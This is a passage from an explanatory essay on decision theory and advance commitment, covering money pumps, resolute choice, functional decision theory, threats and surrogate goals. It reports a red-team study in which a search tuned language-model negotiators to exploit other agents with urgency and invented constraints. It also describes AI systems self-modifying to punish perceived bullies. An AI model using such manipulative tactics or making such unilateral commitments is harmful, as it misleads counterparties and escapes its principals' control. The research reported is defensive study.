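2. Some defenders reply that he would have one if he could let a chance device decide, which philosophers call a mixed act. On their view, the instability doesn't count against CDT because it arises only for people who have no such device.
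3. But the device changes the problem. The man had two options, and now he has one for every possible pair of odds. Death must also be unable to predict the result, so his chance of survival with a fair coin rises from almost nothing to 50%.
4. Good advice in this easier problem does not make up for bad advice in the original one. It would be useful to have the device, but it would also be useful to know everything, and a theory can't ignore its bad results for people who don't.
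5. The power to bind oneself also adds options, so it too replaces the original problem with an easier one. Telling Eve that she would have been fine with a lock amounts to telling her that she would have been fine in some other situation.

Meacham accepts a weaker principle, that a theory is not at fault for a bad result if no theory could avoid it without binding. This doesn't help CDT, because some theories do avoid these results without binding. For example, Eve could stop in time without a lock if she followed the rule of doing whatever she would have bound herself to do.

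A defender of Arntzenius and colleagues can reply that such a rule must at some point let Eve refuse a piece that she would be better off accepting, whatever she does about the rest. That is a real drawback of the rule, and it makes their view fairly plausible in her case. Their view is much less plausible for the buyer of the boxes. He could avoid his loss by following a theory on which he should buy nothing, so it is hard to blame the loss entirely on his inability to bind himself.

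### Judging one decision at a time

Hedden also defends people who end up with a foreseeable loss, but he does so by asking what rationality applies to. He reconstructs the reasoning behind money-pump arguments in three steps:

- Preferences are irrational if, in some situation, a person who has them is bound to do something they ought not to do.
- The pie owner's preferences have this effect, because the owner ought to accept each trade but ought not to accept all three.
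- The preferences are therefore irrational.

Hedden rejects the second step because he denies that "ought" applies to the three trades taken together. What a person rationally ought to do should be something they can usually work out for themselves, something others can fairly criticise them for not doing, and something one would expect a rational person to do. So it must be within their power, and they must believe that it is. A hiker who could ford a swollen creek but seriously doubts that they can is not irrational to look for another crossing. Hedden concludes that a person's options are only the decisions they can make now. Refusing all three trades is not one of those decisions unless the pie owner can bind themselves.

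He applies this to people whose preferences shift as well. In a case by Tom Dougherty, a patient dislikes risk and cares more about future pain than past pain. A coin toss has determined the length of her operations. On heads, she has four hours of painful surgery on Tuesday and one on Thursday, and on tails she has three hours on Thursday only. She will not remember on Wednesday whether she had surgery the day before. She may take one pill on Monday and another on Wednesday, which change the length of Thursday's surgery in minutes:

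| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Monday's pill | −29 | +31 |
| Wednesday's pill | +30 | −30 |
| Both pills | +1 | +1 |

On Monday, heads would mean more pain to come, so the first pill narrows the range of pain she might face. By Wednesday, tails would mean more pain to come, and the second pill does the same. She takes both and gets an extra minute of pain however the coin landed. She has the same reason as the pie owner to want the offers taken away, although her ranking of outcomes changes as Tuesday passes and the pie owner's never does. On Hedden's view, the extra minute doesn't prove that her preferences are irrational.

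Hedden's view seems to permit too much. Doody (2019), in *If There Are No Diachronic Norms of Rationality*, imagines someone who pays a nickel to swap a banana for an apple, then pays another nickel to swap back. The two trades together look irrational, but if Hedden is right, it isn't clear what the mistake was. Doody tries to explain why they look irrational by comparing two game shows.

In one game show, you put a $50 voucher in the box with the beach holiday because you expect to choose that box. Then you feel more like skiing, so you take the box with the ski holiday and lose the voucher. In the other show, you don't know which box contains the holiday you want. You put the voucher in the box that has a 5/6 chance of containing it, learn that the holiday is in the other box, and take that one. You lose the voucher both times, but you look foolish only in the first show. Doody argues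 that people want to be able to tell flattering and believable stories about themselves. In the first show, you could have hidden your change of mind by taking the beach holiday. In the second, everyone could see that you had lost a bet, so you had nothing to hide.

Doody's account may well explain why other people would judge you harshly. But the person with the banana has lost two nickels even if nobody is watching, and an agent that cared only about money would still seem to have gone wrong. Doody replies that we shouldn't fully trust our intuitions about such an agent. Hedden could add that even if something is wrong with the person, it need not be their preferences. They might, for instance, have formed a belief badly or lack self-control.

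Hedden's view fits Eve and the pie owner best, since each of their choices makes sense on its own. They still lose, so they still have reason to want a lock. The view offers less help to the buyer in the original Adversarial Offer. His average loss doesn't come from a sequence of choices but from a single purchase, which he can make or decline.

### Keeping to a plan

The philosophers David Gauthier and Edward McClennen think that a rational agent often doesn't need to bind itself in advance, because it can be rational to carry out a plan that was worth making. *Temptation and Preference-Based Instrumental Rationality* sets out Gauthier's version, in which someone who has given an assurance keeps it unless they expect to do worse by keeping it than they would have done by never giving it.

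Suppose farmer A promises to return B's help. If A keeps the promise, both get help with the harvest. A prefers this to what would have happened if he had never promised, which is that each would have harvested alone, so he keeps his word. B can foresee this and therefore helps him. The same comparison would keep Eve in the Garden, since stopping after ten pieces is far better than what would have happened without a plan.

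Resolute choice does much less for someone who has to refuse an offer in order to deter it. Suppose the responder resolves to turn down anything under $6, and the proposer offers $1 anyway. If she refuses, she gets nothing, whereas without the resolution she would have had $1. Under Gauthier's test she therefore need not keep the resolution, so a proposer who knows that she uses the test has no reason to offer more. A ransom victim is in the same position once the attack has happened. A stricter kind of resolute choice, which requires people to carry out the best plan whatever happens, would make both of them refuse. The victim would then have to suffer a large loss for a deterrent that had already failed.

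Whether Gauthier's test helps Rhoda depends on what she would have done without a plan. If she would have gambled, then under the test she should gamble, since she prefers that once the offer has come. If she would have paid to bind herself, she should refuse, because keeping to the plan gets her the same million without the fee. Resolute choice is also harder to defend for her than for the farmers, because her view of gambles changes.

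*Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (2026) proves a result about contracts that has a similar limit. One party decides whether to accept a contract, and the other then decides whether to honour it. If the second party is resolute, it can plan to honour the contract and treat that plan as binding, which gives the first party a reason to accept. But the first party might accept even if it expected a little cheating. In that case, the second party does at least as well by planning to cheat a little as by planning to comply, so resolute choice no longer supports full compliance, and outside incentives may still be necessary.

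Critics often test resolute choice with Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007). A billionaire will pay you $1 million if, at midnight, you intend to drink a toxin the following afternoon. The toxin would make you ill for a day. You don't have to drink it to get the money, which will arrive hours earlier, but it is hard to intend to drink something you know you won't. Gauthier and McClennen conclude that if you did well to form the plan, you should drink the toxin, a conclusion many philosophers find absurd.

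Michael Bratman holds the more modest view that one should normally keep to a plan if one would later regret abandoning it. This gives the self-torturer a reason to stop, since he would regret reaching setting 1,000. It gives no reason to drink the toxin or to turn down $1, because few people would regret avoiding a day's illness or gaining a dollar. On his view, therefore, binding is unnecessary in some of the coordination cases but not in bargaining.

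Sergio Tenenbaum and Diana Raffman doubt that the self-torturer needs a plan. They compare him to someone who takes a break from writing an important memo to browse the web. One more second of browsing never prevents this person from finishing the memo, but at some point the browsing has to stop. Tenenbaum and Raffman think a rational person may do something other than what seems best at a given moment, and only has to do so often enough to get the memo written.

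A more general objection to resolute choice is that a past plan shouldn't affect what it is rational to do now. Bradley discusses this objection in *Pick the sugar*, in the case of the traveller who could choose between scuba and safari. Suppose two travellers have the same preferences and face the same two boxes, one of which also contains $50. One traveller put the money there herself and planned to take that box, and the other has just arrived. If plans bind, the first must take the box with the money, while the second may take either. Adam Elga objects that nothing in their present preferences explains the difference.

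A supporter of resolute choice can say that the first traveller's plan explains it. People pay for locks because they ignore plans, so the objection assumes the principle in dispute. Bradley agrees with supporters of planning that it is irrational for her to give up the $50, but looks for a solution that doesn't rely on resolute choice. Bermúdez, in *Pitfalls for realistic decision theory*, thinks that making room for resoluteness brings decision theory's aim of assessing people's choices into conflict with its aim of guiding them.

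### Choosing a policy

Meacham describes a theory that asks for neither willpower nor an earlier plan. His cohesive decision theory tells an agent to do whatever it would have bound itself to do at the start. It uses the formula for the value of a plan, with the probabilities and utilities that the agent had initially:

C(*s*) = sum over all *z* of P₀(*z* given *s*) × u₀(*z*)

The agent finds a plan *s* for which this is highest, then does what *s* prescribes for the agent's present situation. Updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, is based on much the same idea.

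If the predictor in the transparent-boxes case is right 99% of the time, then by the evidential version of the formula, a plan to take one box whatever one sees is worth 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000. A plan to take both is worth 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000. Under the theory, the agent should therefore take one box. About one time in a hundred, the agent will see that this box is empty and will still have to take only that box and leave the $1,000 behind.

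One objection to Meacham's theory is that it requires people to act on beliefs they no longer hold. Meacham replies that the plan does take account of what the agent has learned, because it prescribes different acts for different situations, and that requiring the agent to re-evaluate the plan itself would assume that ordinary decision theory is correct. He admits that his own theory has other odd results. Under it, an alcoholic should go to the bar even if she will probably drink, because the best plan is to go and not drink. It is also unclear which beliefs count as initial. Using a person's first beliefs seems arbitrary, so Meacham prefers the beliefs that the person ought to have had before receiving any evidence.

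Functional decision theory, which judges acts by what would happen if it recommended them, can also help people cooperate. Suppose two clones are in separate cells. If both confess, each gets five years, and if both stay silent, each gets one. If only one confesses, that one goes free and the other gets ten years. CDT recommends confessing. If both clones follow functional decision theory and know that they both do, each reasons that the theory will recommend the same act to both, so they stay silent.

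Schwarz objects that nobody has explained how to do the calculation. If the theory in fact recommends silence, the agent must still work out what would happen if it recommended confessing. What the theory recommends is a matter of mathematics, so the agent must suppose something mathematically impossible, and anything follows from such a supposition. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that this is the main open problem for their theory.

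Schwarz also describes a man who knows that having a child would make him miserable, but who prefers a miserable life to never having existed. He has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed functional decision theory. If people who followed the theory didn't have children, he might never have been born, so if he follows it, he will have a child. But he already exists whatever he chooses, so a CDT agent in his place would not have a child and would have a much better life.

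Supporters of functional decision theory usually reply that its followers do better overall. That depends on how one measures success. Among people already facing a blackmailer, those who pay do better, but those who refuse may do better if one also counts the blackmail that people avoid. Schwarz suggests asking which rule an engineer should give an agent built for a particular environment. The answer would change if someone in that environment punished followers of functional decision theory. For a world like ours, Schwarz would build an agent that follows causal decision theory and cares about other people. Such an agent would also stay silent if it were one of the clones.

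Neal adds that functional decision theory doesn't always make its followers rich in Newcomb's problem either. Its case for taking one box relies on a predictor that models the agent's own reasoning, but the more realistic predictor Neal describes looks only at what similar people have done. Neal argues that if the question "Why aren't you rich?" counts against CDT in this problem, it counts just as much against functional decision theory.

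In *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, Sjölander (2026) complains that authors often say one theory outperforms another without defining good performance. He proposes imagining that everyone in a population has to follow a given theory, as they might after a change in education or policy, and comparing the results. He shows that, under certain assumptions, the theory that performs best by this measure is a new one, which tells each agent to choose the act from which it estimates it would itself gain the most. The measure still requires a choice of population, because a rule that does well among people who have yet to meet a blackmailer may do badly among those who already have.

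Theories that tell an agent to choose a whole policy, rather than each act separately, would make binding unnecessary in more cases than Gauthier's test does. A responder who followed such a theory would refuse $1 if the proposer could predict this, the buyer would not buy any of the boxes, and the driver would keep to the plan he made in the bar. But if other people cannot recognise a policy, it improves their offers no more than a secret commitment would. The self-torturer still has no best policy to choose, and the diner would still pay to remove the burger, since no policy makes it less tempting.

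### What paying for commitment reveals

The responder, Eve and Rhoda would all pay to lose an option, although the passage of time changes none of their rankings of outcomes. Such a payment is therefore not enough to show that someone's preferences are time-inconsistent, and an observer needs other evidence to know why they are paying.

| Possible reason | What an observer could check |
|---|---|
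| Preferences that shift with time | Does the person reverse a choice between two dated rewards as both come closer, with no new information? |
| Other people's responses | Would the person still pay if nobody else could learn of the commitment? |
| Coordination of one's own choices | Would the person gladly accept any one of the offers if it were the only one? |
| A changing view of gambles | Does the demand disappear if no uncertainty clears between the commitment and the choice? |
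| The cost of resisting | Does the person pay to remove an item, but leave it alone when it is still available? |

None of these checks is decisive. A smoker may find cigarettes harder to refuse as the evening goes on, want to impress friends by quitting, and also believe that one more cigarette never matters. The checks also depend on the person understanding the commitment, and many gym members in Carrera and Royer's experiment probably misjudged what theirs was worth.

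People's later choices may not settle the question either. *Rationalizing dynamic choices* (2025) mentions work by Shmaya and Yariv on what we can infer from choices over time if people update their beliefs correctly. Their basic result, in the experimental setting they study, is that "anything goes". An observer who doesn't know what someone learned between two choices may therefore be unable to tell a change in preferences from a change in beliefs.

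People who don't pay for commitment may still have time-inconsistent preferences, so the opposite inference is also unreliable. Some don't foresee that their preferences will change. Others, as Noor argues, are already tempted when they choose the menu of options they will face later. And someone who can keep to a plan has no need to pay, whether or not their preferences will change.

It matters which explanation is right when someone else, such as an employer or a government, is deciding whether to offer the commitment. If a saver's ranking of outcomes will reverse, helping the saver bind themselves means siding with the earlier ranking against the later one, and whoever offers the commitment needs a reason to do so. Eve's case involves no such conflict, because she wants to stay in the Garden before, during and after the offers.

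## When advance refusal protects against manipulation

Manipulation here means designing offers around what one knows about how an agent chooses. It need not involve lying. The seller of the two boxes tells the buyer exactly how she filled them, and Satan hides nothing from Eve. Such offers are worth guarding against only when they leave the agent worse off than if nobody had made them. Ordinary selling also depends on predicting what people will accept, and a baker who makes the bread you like does you no harm.

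In several of the earlier cases, someone has a reason to make such offers. The seller of the boxes earns an average of $0.25 per sale, and whoever trades with the pie owner ends up with the same pies and 30 cents more. Oesterheld and Conitzer think this incentive matters more in practice than Newcomb's problem does. A CDT agent may never meet Newcomb's predictor, but people who can profit from the way it chooses have a reason to look for it.

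A seller can also profit from a buyer's wish to be bound. The buyer would pay up to $0.25 to avoid Tuesday's offer, so the seller can charge him $0.20 not to make it. Someone who convinced the buyer that the boxes were ready could collect this fee without filling any.

With threats, too, the motive depends on what the victim is likely to do. In an example from *Factors of extortion scenarios*, Alice and Bob have $10,000 each. Alice has a button that would destroy all of Bob's money and would cost her $500 to press. She threatens to press it unless he sends her $1,000. If she always carries out her threats and thinks he will pay with probability *q*, threatening him is worth

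1,000*q* − 500(1 − *q*)

to her. This is positive only if *q* is above 1/3, so Bob does not have to refuse every time. If Alice knows that he pays 30% of the time, she expects to lose $50 by threatening him. If she threatens him anyway, he loses $7,300 on average, compared with $10,000 under a policy of always refusing.

### Four defences

An agent that others can predict could change the way it chooses. If it can't or doesn't want to, it has four main ways to protect itself.

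| Defence | What it prevents | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing a whole class of offers | Losses from any offer in the class, even one that looks good | The good offers in the class |
| Judging a series of offers as one choice | Losses that build up over several offers | The effort of foreseeing the series and keeping to a plan |
| Delaying or delegating acceptance | Losses from a judgment that will soon change, or that the delegate doesn't share | Offers that expire, and mistakes by the delegate |
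| Avoiding the person who makes the offers | Anything that person might propose | All dealings with that person, and any fee for staying away |

Whether a refusal should be public depends on whether accepting or refusing causes the harm. A lock on the dial protects the self-torturer even if nobody else knows about it, because he is harmed only by turning the dial further. But a threat is carried out when the victim refuses, so a secret policy of refusing threats, which deters no one, can only make things worse.

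The pie owner would keep the 30 cents by treating the series as one choice between making all three trades and making none. Oesterheld and Conitzer consider a version of CDT that works this way, carrying out on Tuesday the policy it would have committed to on Monday. This agent turns down the opt-out because opting out costs $0.20 and buying no box is free. But if the boxes came without Monday's offer, there would be no earlier choice to combine with Tuesday's, and the agent would still buy one and lose $0.25 on average.

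It is also hard to say where a series begins. Suppose an agent decides on Thursday whether to eat a peppermint, a predictor scans its brain on Friday, and it faces Newcomb's problem on Saturday. If the agent chooses its policy at its first decision, it should take one box, because a commitment made on Thursday could still influence the prediction. Without the peppermint, its first decision would come after the scan, so it should take both. Oesterheld and Conitzer expect defenders of CDT to find this dependence on the peppermint unacceptable. A manipulator can exploit the same difficulty by presenting each trade as the last.

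Delay helps an agent who will soon see the offer differently. The buyer of the boxes changes his mind as soon as he has paid, so a right to return his box would protect him. Even if there were a small fee for returns, he might foresee returning the box and so not buy it. But delay does not help Eve, who would want piece 37 however long she thought about it, or Rhoda, whose gamble will look just as good tomorrow.

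A delegate is useful only if they would decide differently from the person they act for. Oesterheld and Conitzer imagine that the buyer's wife, who shares his bank account and his beliefs, makes Monday's decision for him. If both of them follow CDT, she pays the $0.20. He would do better to let someone who follows EDT answer the seller on Tuesday.

Avoidance requires the least understanding, since the agent doesn't need to know how the trick works. It is impossible if the other party can reach the agent anyway, as a kidnapper can. It also works badly against someone who charges the agent for avoiding them, because they then profit from the agent's fear of their offers.

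### What a blanket refusal costs

Suppose a couple receives 100 offers a year by telephone. A good offer is worth $50 to them and a bad one costs them $200. They can't tell which is which, and every offer sounds attractive, so they accept them all. If *b* is the share of bad offers, accepting is worth

50(1 − *b*) − 200*b* = 50 − 250*b*

dollars per offer. A service that blocked every call would leave them with 0, so they should want it, if it is free, when *b* is above 20%. In general, if a good offer brings a gain of *G* and a bad one a loss of *L*, blanket refusal is better when

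*b* > *G*/(*G* + *L*)

If a bad offer could cost the couple $5,000, they should block all the calls as soon as 1% of them are bad.

If the couple gets 90 good offers a year worth $50 each and ten bad ones that lose them $200 each, accepting everything earns them 90 × $50 − 10 × $200 = $2,500, which they would give up by blocking the calls. But salespeople may pass on the numbers of people who always say yes. If this brings the couple 30 more bad offers a year, accepting everything loses them 40 × $200 − 90 × $50 = $3,500. They break even when 20% of offers are bad, and that share has risen from 10% to 31%. An agent that bases its policy on the offers it received before others learned how it chooses may therefore refuse too few.

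The couple, who now receive 90 good offers and 40 bad ones a year, might prefer a filter. If it stopped 10% of the good offers and 80% of the bad ones, 81 good and 8 bad would get through, and the couple would earn 81 × $50 − 8 × $200 = $2,450 a year. However, people would also know how the filter chooses, and could design offers to get past it.

### An opponent that learns what works

One experiment shows how much such design can achieve. In *Profit is the Red Team*, Wang, Politi and colleagues (2026) had pairs of language-model agents divide 100 units within ten turns. Each agent had costs of 30, so a deal left 40 units of profit to share. If they failed to agree, both got zero. The team held one agent fixed while a search program repeatedly rewrote the other's instructions and kept the versions that earned the most.

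Before the search, the opponent earned between 20 and 22 on average, or about half the profit. Afterwards it earned between 39 and 65, depending on which of six models it faced. Its average was above 40 against five of the six, so those agents were accepting deals worse than no deal. It relied mainly on bargaining tactics such as urgency and invented constraints, and less on the attacks that security tests usually cover.

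The team then showed each model its own worst episodes, asked it to write a short list of rules, and added the rules to its instructions. The models' average profits against the same opponents had ranged from −25 to −2.4. With the rules, they ranged from 1.6 to 9.3. The rules stopped the losses, but the agents still got much less than an even share, which would have been 20. The opponents in this test could not adapt to the rules. Wang and colleagues report preliminary evidence that the rules also work against retrained opponents in most settings, though a minority of cases needed further rounds of training.

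Many of these agents lost money because they believed false statements about the game. The results are therefore better evidence about gullible agents than about Eve or Rhoda, who understand their situations perfectly.

### Telling a threat from a trade

An agent may want to refuse threats but still accept fair trades. This is difficult because both have the same form, in which one party will do something if, and only if, the other does something. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on coercion observes that "Your money or your life" could come from a robber or from a pharmaceutical company. Most philosophers tell the two apart by setting a baseline and calling the proposal a threat if refusing it would leave the recipient worse off than that baseline.

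Robert Nozick took the baseline to be the normal or expected course of events, and saw that this is ambiguous. In his example, a slave owner who regularly beats a slave proposes to skip the next beating if the slave does a certain task. This is an offer compared with what usually happens, but a threat compared with what ought to happen. When the two baselines conflict, Nozick suggested using the one the recipient prefers. Alan Wertheimer defended a moral baseline, set mainly by the recipient's rights, and added that a threat coerces someone only if it leaves them no reasonable choice but to give in.

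Others look at what the proposer contributes. According to *Coercion* (2026), a handout for an ethics course, Harry Frankfurt objected that a merchant who raises prices makes customers worse off than before but is only making a poorer offer. He preferred a "subtraction baseline", which is how things would go without the other party. David Zimmerman considered an employer who prevents someone stranded on an island from building a boat, then offers her starvation wages. He thought the baseline should be her situation without that interference.

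A more useful question for someone deciding whether to bind herself is what the other party would have done if he had been sure she would refuse. Suppose a neighbour offers to turn down his loud music for $10. He may love loud music, or he may play it only because people pay him to stop. The noise and the price are the same in both cases, but if he knew she would refuse to pay, she would get silence only in the second.

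| Proposal | Compared with what usually happens | Compared with the other party's absence | Compared with what they would do if certain of refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| A robber demands a wallet | Threat | Threat | Threat |
| The slave owner offers to skip a beating | Offer | Threat | Offer |
| A neighbour who loves loud music asks for $10 | Offer | Threat | Offer |
| A neighbour plays music every night to get paid | Offer | Threat | Threat |
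| A merchant raises prices | Threat | Offer | Depends on what customers refuse |

The last column shows when a reputation for refusing would help, but not who is in the right. The slave would be worse off if he could not accept, since the owner would beat him as usual, yet the owner has no right to beat him at all. This baseline also does not separate extortion from hard bargaining. The merchant might keep the old price if he knew that customers would refuse the new one, but he would close the shop if he knew that they would refuse any price. Customers who bind themselves against the increase are acting like the responder who binds herself to refuse $1.

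People also disagree about what would have happened. In the model in *extortion and trade negotiations*, a threat is extortion only if the extorter does best when the victim gives in, the victim does worse by giving in than under some default, and carrying out the threat leaves both worse off than the default. Alice's button fits this description. By default, she and Bob have $10,000 each. If Bob pays, Alice has $11,000 and he has $9,000. If Alice presses the button, she has $9,500 and he has nothing.

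In real cases, the default is less clear. During the Cuban missile crisis, the Americans took the default to be a Cuba without nuclear missiles. The Soviet Union thought countries could station missiles on an ally's territory, as the United States had done in Turkey. A photographer who takes pictures of an adulterous couple and sells them the pictures at a high price looks like a blackmailer, but the couple may have walked into a picture he was taking of someone else. He may then be charging them for the income he gives up by not using it.

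Refusing in advance is also pointless if the other party would gain by doing what they announce. A borrower who commits never to give in to threats will not deter a bank that warns of repossession, because taking the house is the bank's best way to recover the money.

### When refusers meet

Even agents that want only to resist extortion can end up fighting each other. *The Commitment Races problem* argues that agents who care only about consequences have reason to commit themselves before others do, and so before they have thought enough about it. In its example, two AI systems alter themselves to punish anyone who bullies them. One regards demanding more than the Nash bargaining solution as bullying, and the other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. Both are standard definitions of a reasonable division. The first maximises the product of the two sides' gains, while the second gives each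 side the same fraction of its maximum possible gain. These divisions can differ, so each system may punish the other for a demand the other considers reasonable.

Suppose the systems are dividing $100, and system B can use at most $50. The product of their gains is highest when each gets $50. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each two thirds of its maximum, so A gets $66.67 and B gets $33.33. If A has adopted the Kalai–Smorodinsky standard and B has adopted the product standard, A will treat B's demand for $50 as bullying, and B will treat A's demand for $66.67 the same way. Their commitments may leave both with nothing, as incompatible demands can in ordinary bargaining.

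The post argues that such disasters would be serious enough to justify more thought, without claiming that they are likely. A waiting period before commitments took effect would let each side see what the other had decided and withdraw, although each might wait for the other to withdraw first.

### Making failed threats less harmful

A policy of refusing to give in to threats does the most harm when someone makes a threat anyway and carries it out. Surrogate goals are one proposal for making this harmless. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) describes a surrogate goal as an extra goal that a person gives an AI agent to draw threats away from what the person cares about.

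Suppose Bob lets an agent negotiate for him and makes it care as much about stopping Alice from burning $500 of her own money as about stopping her from pressing the button. Alice can now threaten to burn the money, which costs her as much as pressing the button, and the agent is just as likely to pay. But if the agent refuses and she carries out the threat, Bob loses nothing. If the agent pays 70% of the time, his expected loss from each threat falls from 0.7 × $1,000 + 0.3 × $10,000 = $3,700 to $700.

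Alice is no worse off under this arrangement, so she has no reason to commit herself against it, though she might against a policy of refusing every threat. She also has no reason to prefer the harmless threat, so Oesterheld and colleagues suggest making the agent slightly less willing to give in to the harmful one. If Alice doesn't believe that the agent has the surrogate goal, she will threaten to press the button as before. *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, from the Center on Long-Term Risk, points out that the surrogate goal then doesn't help, but that Bob is no worse off than he would have been without it.

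Oesterheld and colleagues tested whether language models could treat the two kinds of threat alike. They used 101 scenarios, each with an ordinary threat, an equally expensive threat to burn money, and a pointless threat, such as one to spend the money on pineapple pizzas. In early trials, some models seemed inclined never to give in, and even strong models often gave in to pointless threats as readily as to real ones. The team therefore adjusted the instructions before comparing four methods.

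The simplest method, explaining the surrogate goal in the prompt, worked poorly. Training a model on examples worked much better. So did a three-step procedure that detects a threat to burn money, translates it into the ordinary threat, and has the model answer the translation without seeing the original. This was true with or without extra training for the second step. In 1,216 situations where money might burn but nobody was making a threat, the three-step procedure changed the models' choices by no more than about 5%, while training on examples changed them by about 9%. The models date from 2023 and 2024.

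Neither this experiment nor the one by Wang and colleagues tests advance refusal directly, because the researchers imposed the new behaviour instead of letting the agents choose whether to bind themselves. Chlaß and Miettinen's participants had that choice, but they faced ordinary proposers who had not been trained to exploit them.

Surrogate goals are an example of a safe Pareto improvement, a change to a game that makes no player worse off, however they would have played the original. *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) illustrates the idea with Chicken, in which each of two players can dare or swerve. In this version, player 2 can also concede, which gives player 1 a payoff of 8 and player 2 nothing. Player 2 would never concede, because swerving is always better for them.

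Before playing, the two players agree to write "dare" or "swerve" on pieces of paper and to let the result determine what they do. The table shows the original and new payoffs, with player 1's payoff listed first.

| | Player 2 dares | Player 2 swerves |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 dares | −9, −9 becomes −2, −2 | 5, 1 becomes 5, 3 |
| Player 1 swerves | 1, 5 becomes 3, 5 | 3, 3 becomes 4, 4 |

If player 1 writes "dare" and player 2 writes "swerve", player 2 concedes and player 1 hands over 3 of the 8. If both write "dare", they let chance decide whether both actually dare (probability 5/12) or both swerve (7/12). Each new payoff is half the old one plus 2.5, so the players should rank every gamble as they did before. Someone who would have dared in the original game should still write "dare", and the two don't have to agree on who would have won.

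The argument requires both players to treat the new game exactly like the old one and to be able to trust each other's commitments. In *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025) study arrangements based on promises, including promises not to use certain actions, where others can tell by watching the game if a promise is broken.

### Offers that change the taker

Some offers are dangerous because accepting them changes what the agent values. Eliezer Yudkowsky discusses a utopia in a novel by John C. Wright, where superintelligent machines give adults the power to edit their own minds. An adult who edits his mind in a moment of anger may destroy his own judgment, and the law forbids anyone to restore it against his will. Yudkowsky argues that giving people powers beyond their own does not always help them. He would prefer that anyone who wanted to rewire their brain had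 to work out the neuroscience first, which would impose a very long delay and might also make them wise enough not to do it.

In a short story by Mir-Montazeri and Kirchner, based on a thought experiment by Scott Alexander, the devil offers Gandhi a trillion dollars for 20% of his goodness. Gandhi thinks of the good the money could do and accepts. The devil then offers $100 million for another 20%, in a deal that would also turn five random people into mass murderers. Gandhi wants to accept this too, but suspects he would have refused it before the first deal. He realises that each deal will make the next one easier to accept, until he no longer wants to do anything good with the money.

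Before taking the second deal, Gandhi asks a student to remind him not to accept another if it is worse. The devil's third offer is $10 million and a yacht for ten more murderers. Gandhi is tempted, but the student shakes their head and he refuses. The devil objects that Gandhi must follow his own moral judgment. Gandhi replies that trusting his students' advice is part of that judgment.

Like Eve, Gandhi faces a series of offers that he should stop accepting at some point. But his case fails the third condition of the three-part test, because his ranking of outcomes changes with each deal. Eve would still want to stay in the Garden after any number of pieces, but Gandhi has to decide while he still has most of his goodness, and he needs a delegate who does not share his new values. His commitment must also hold even if a later Gandhi sincerely thinks it was a mistake. In the story, he still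 cares enough about his students' advice to follow it, but after another deal or two he might not.
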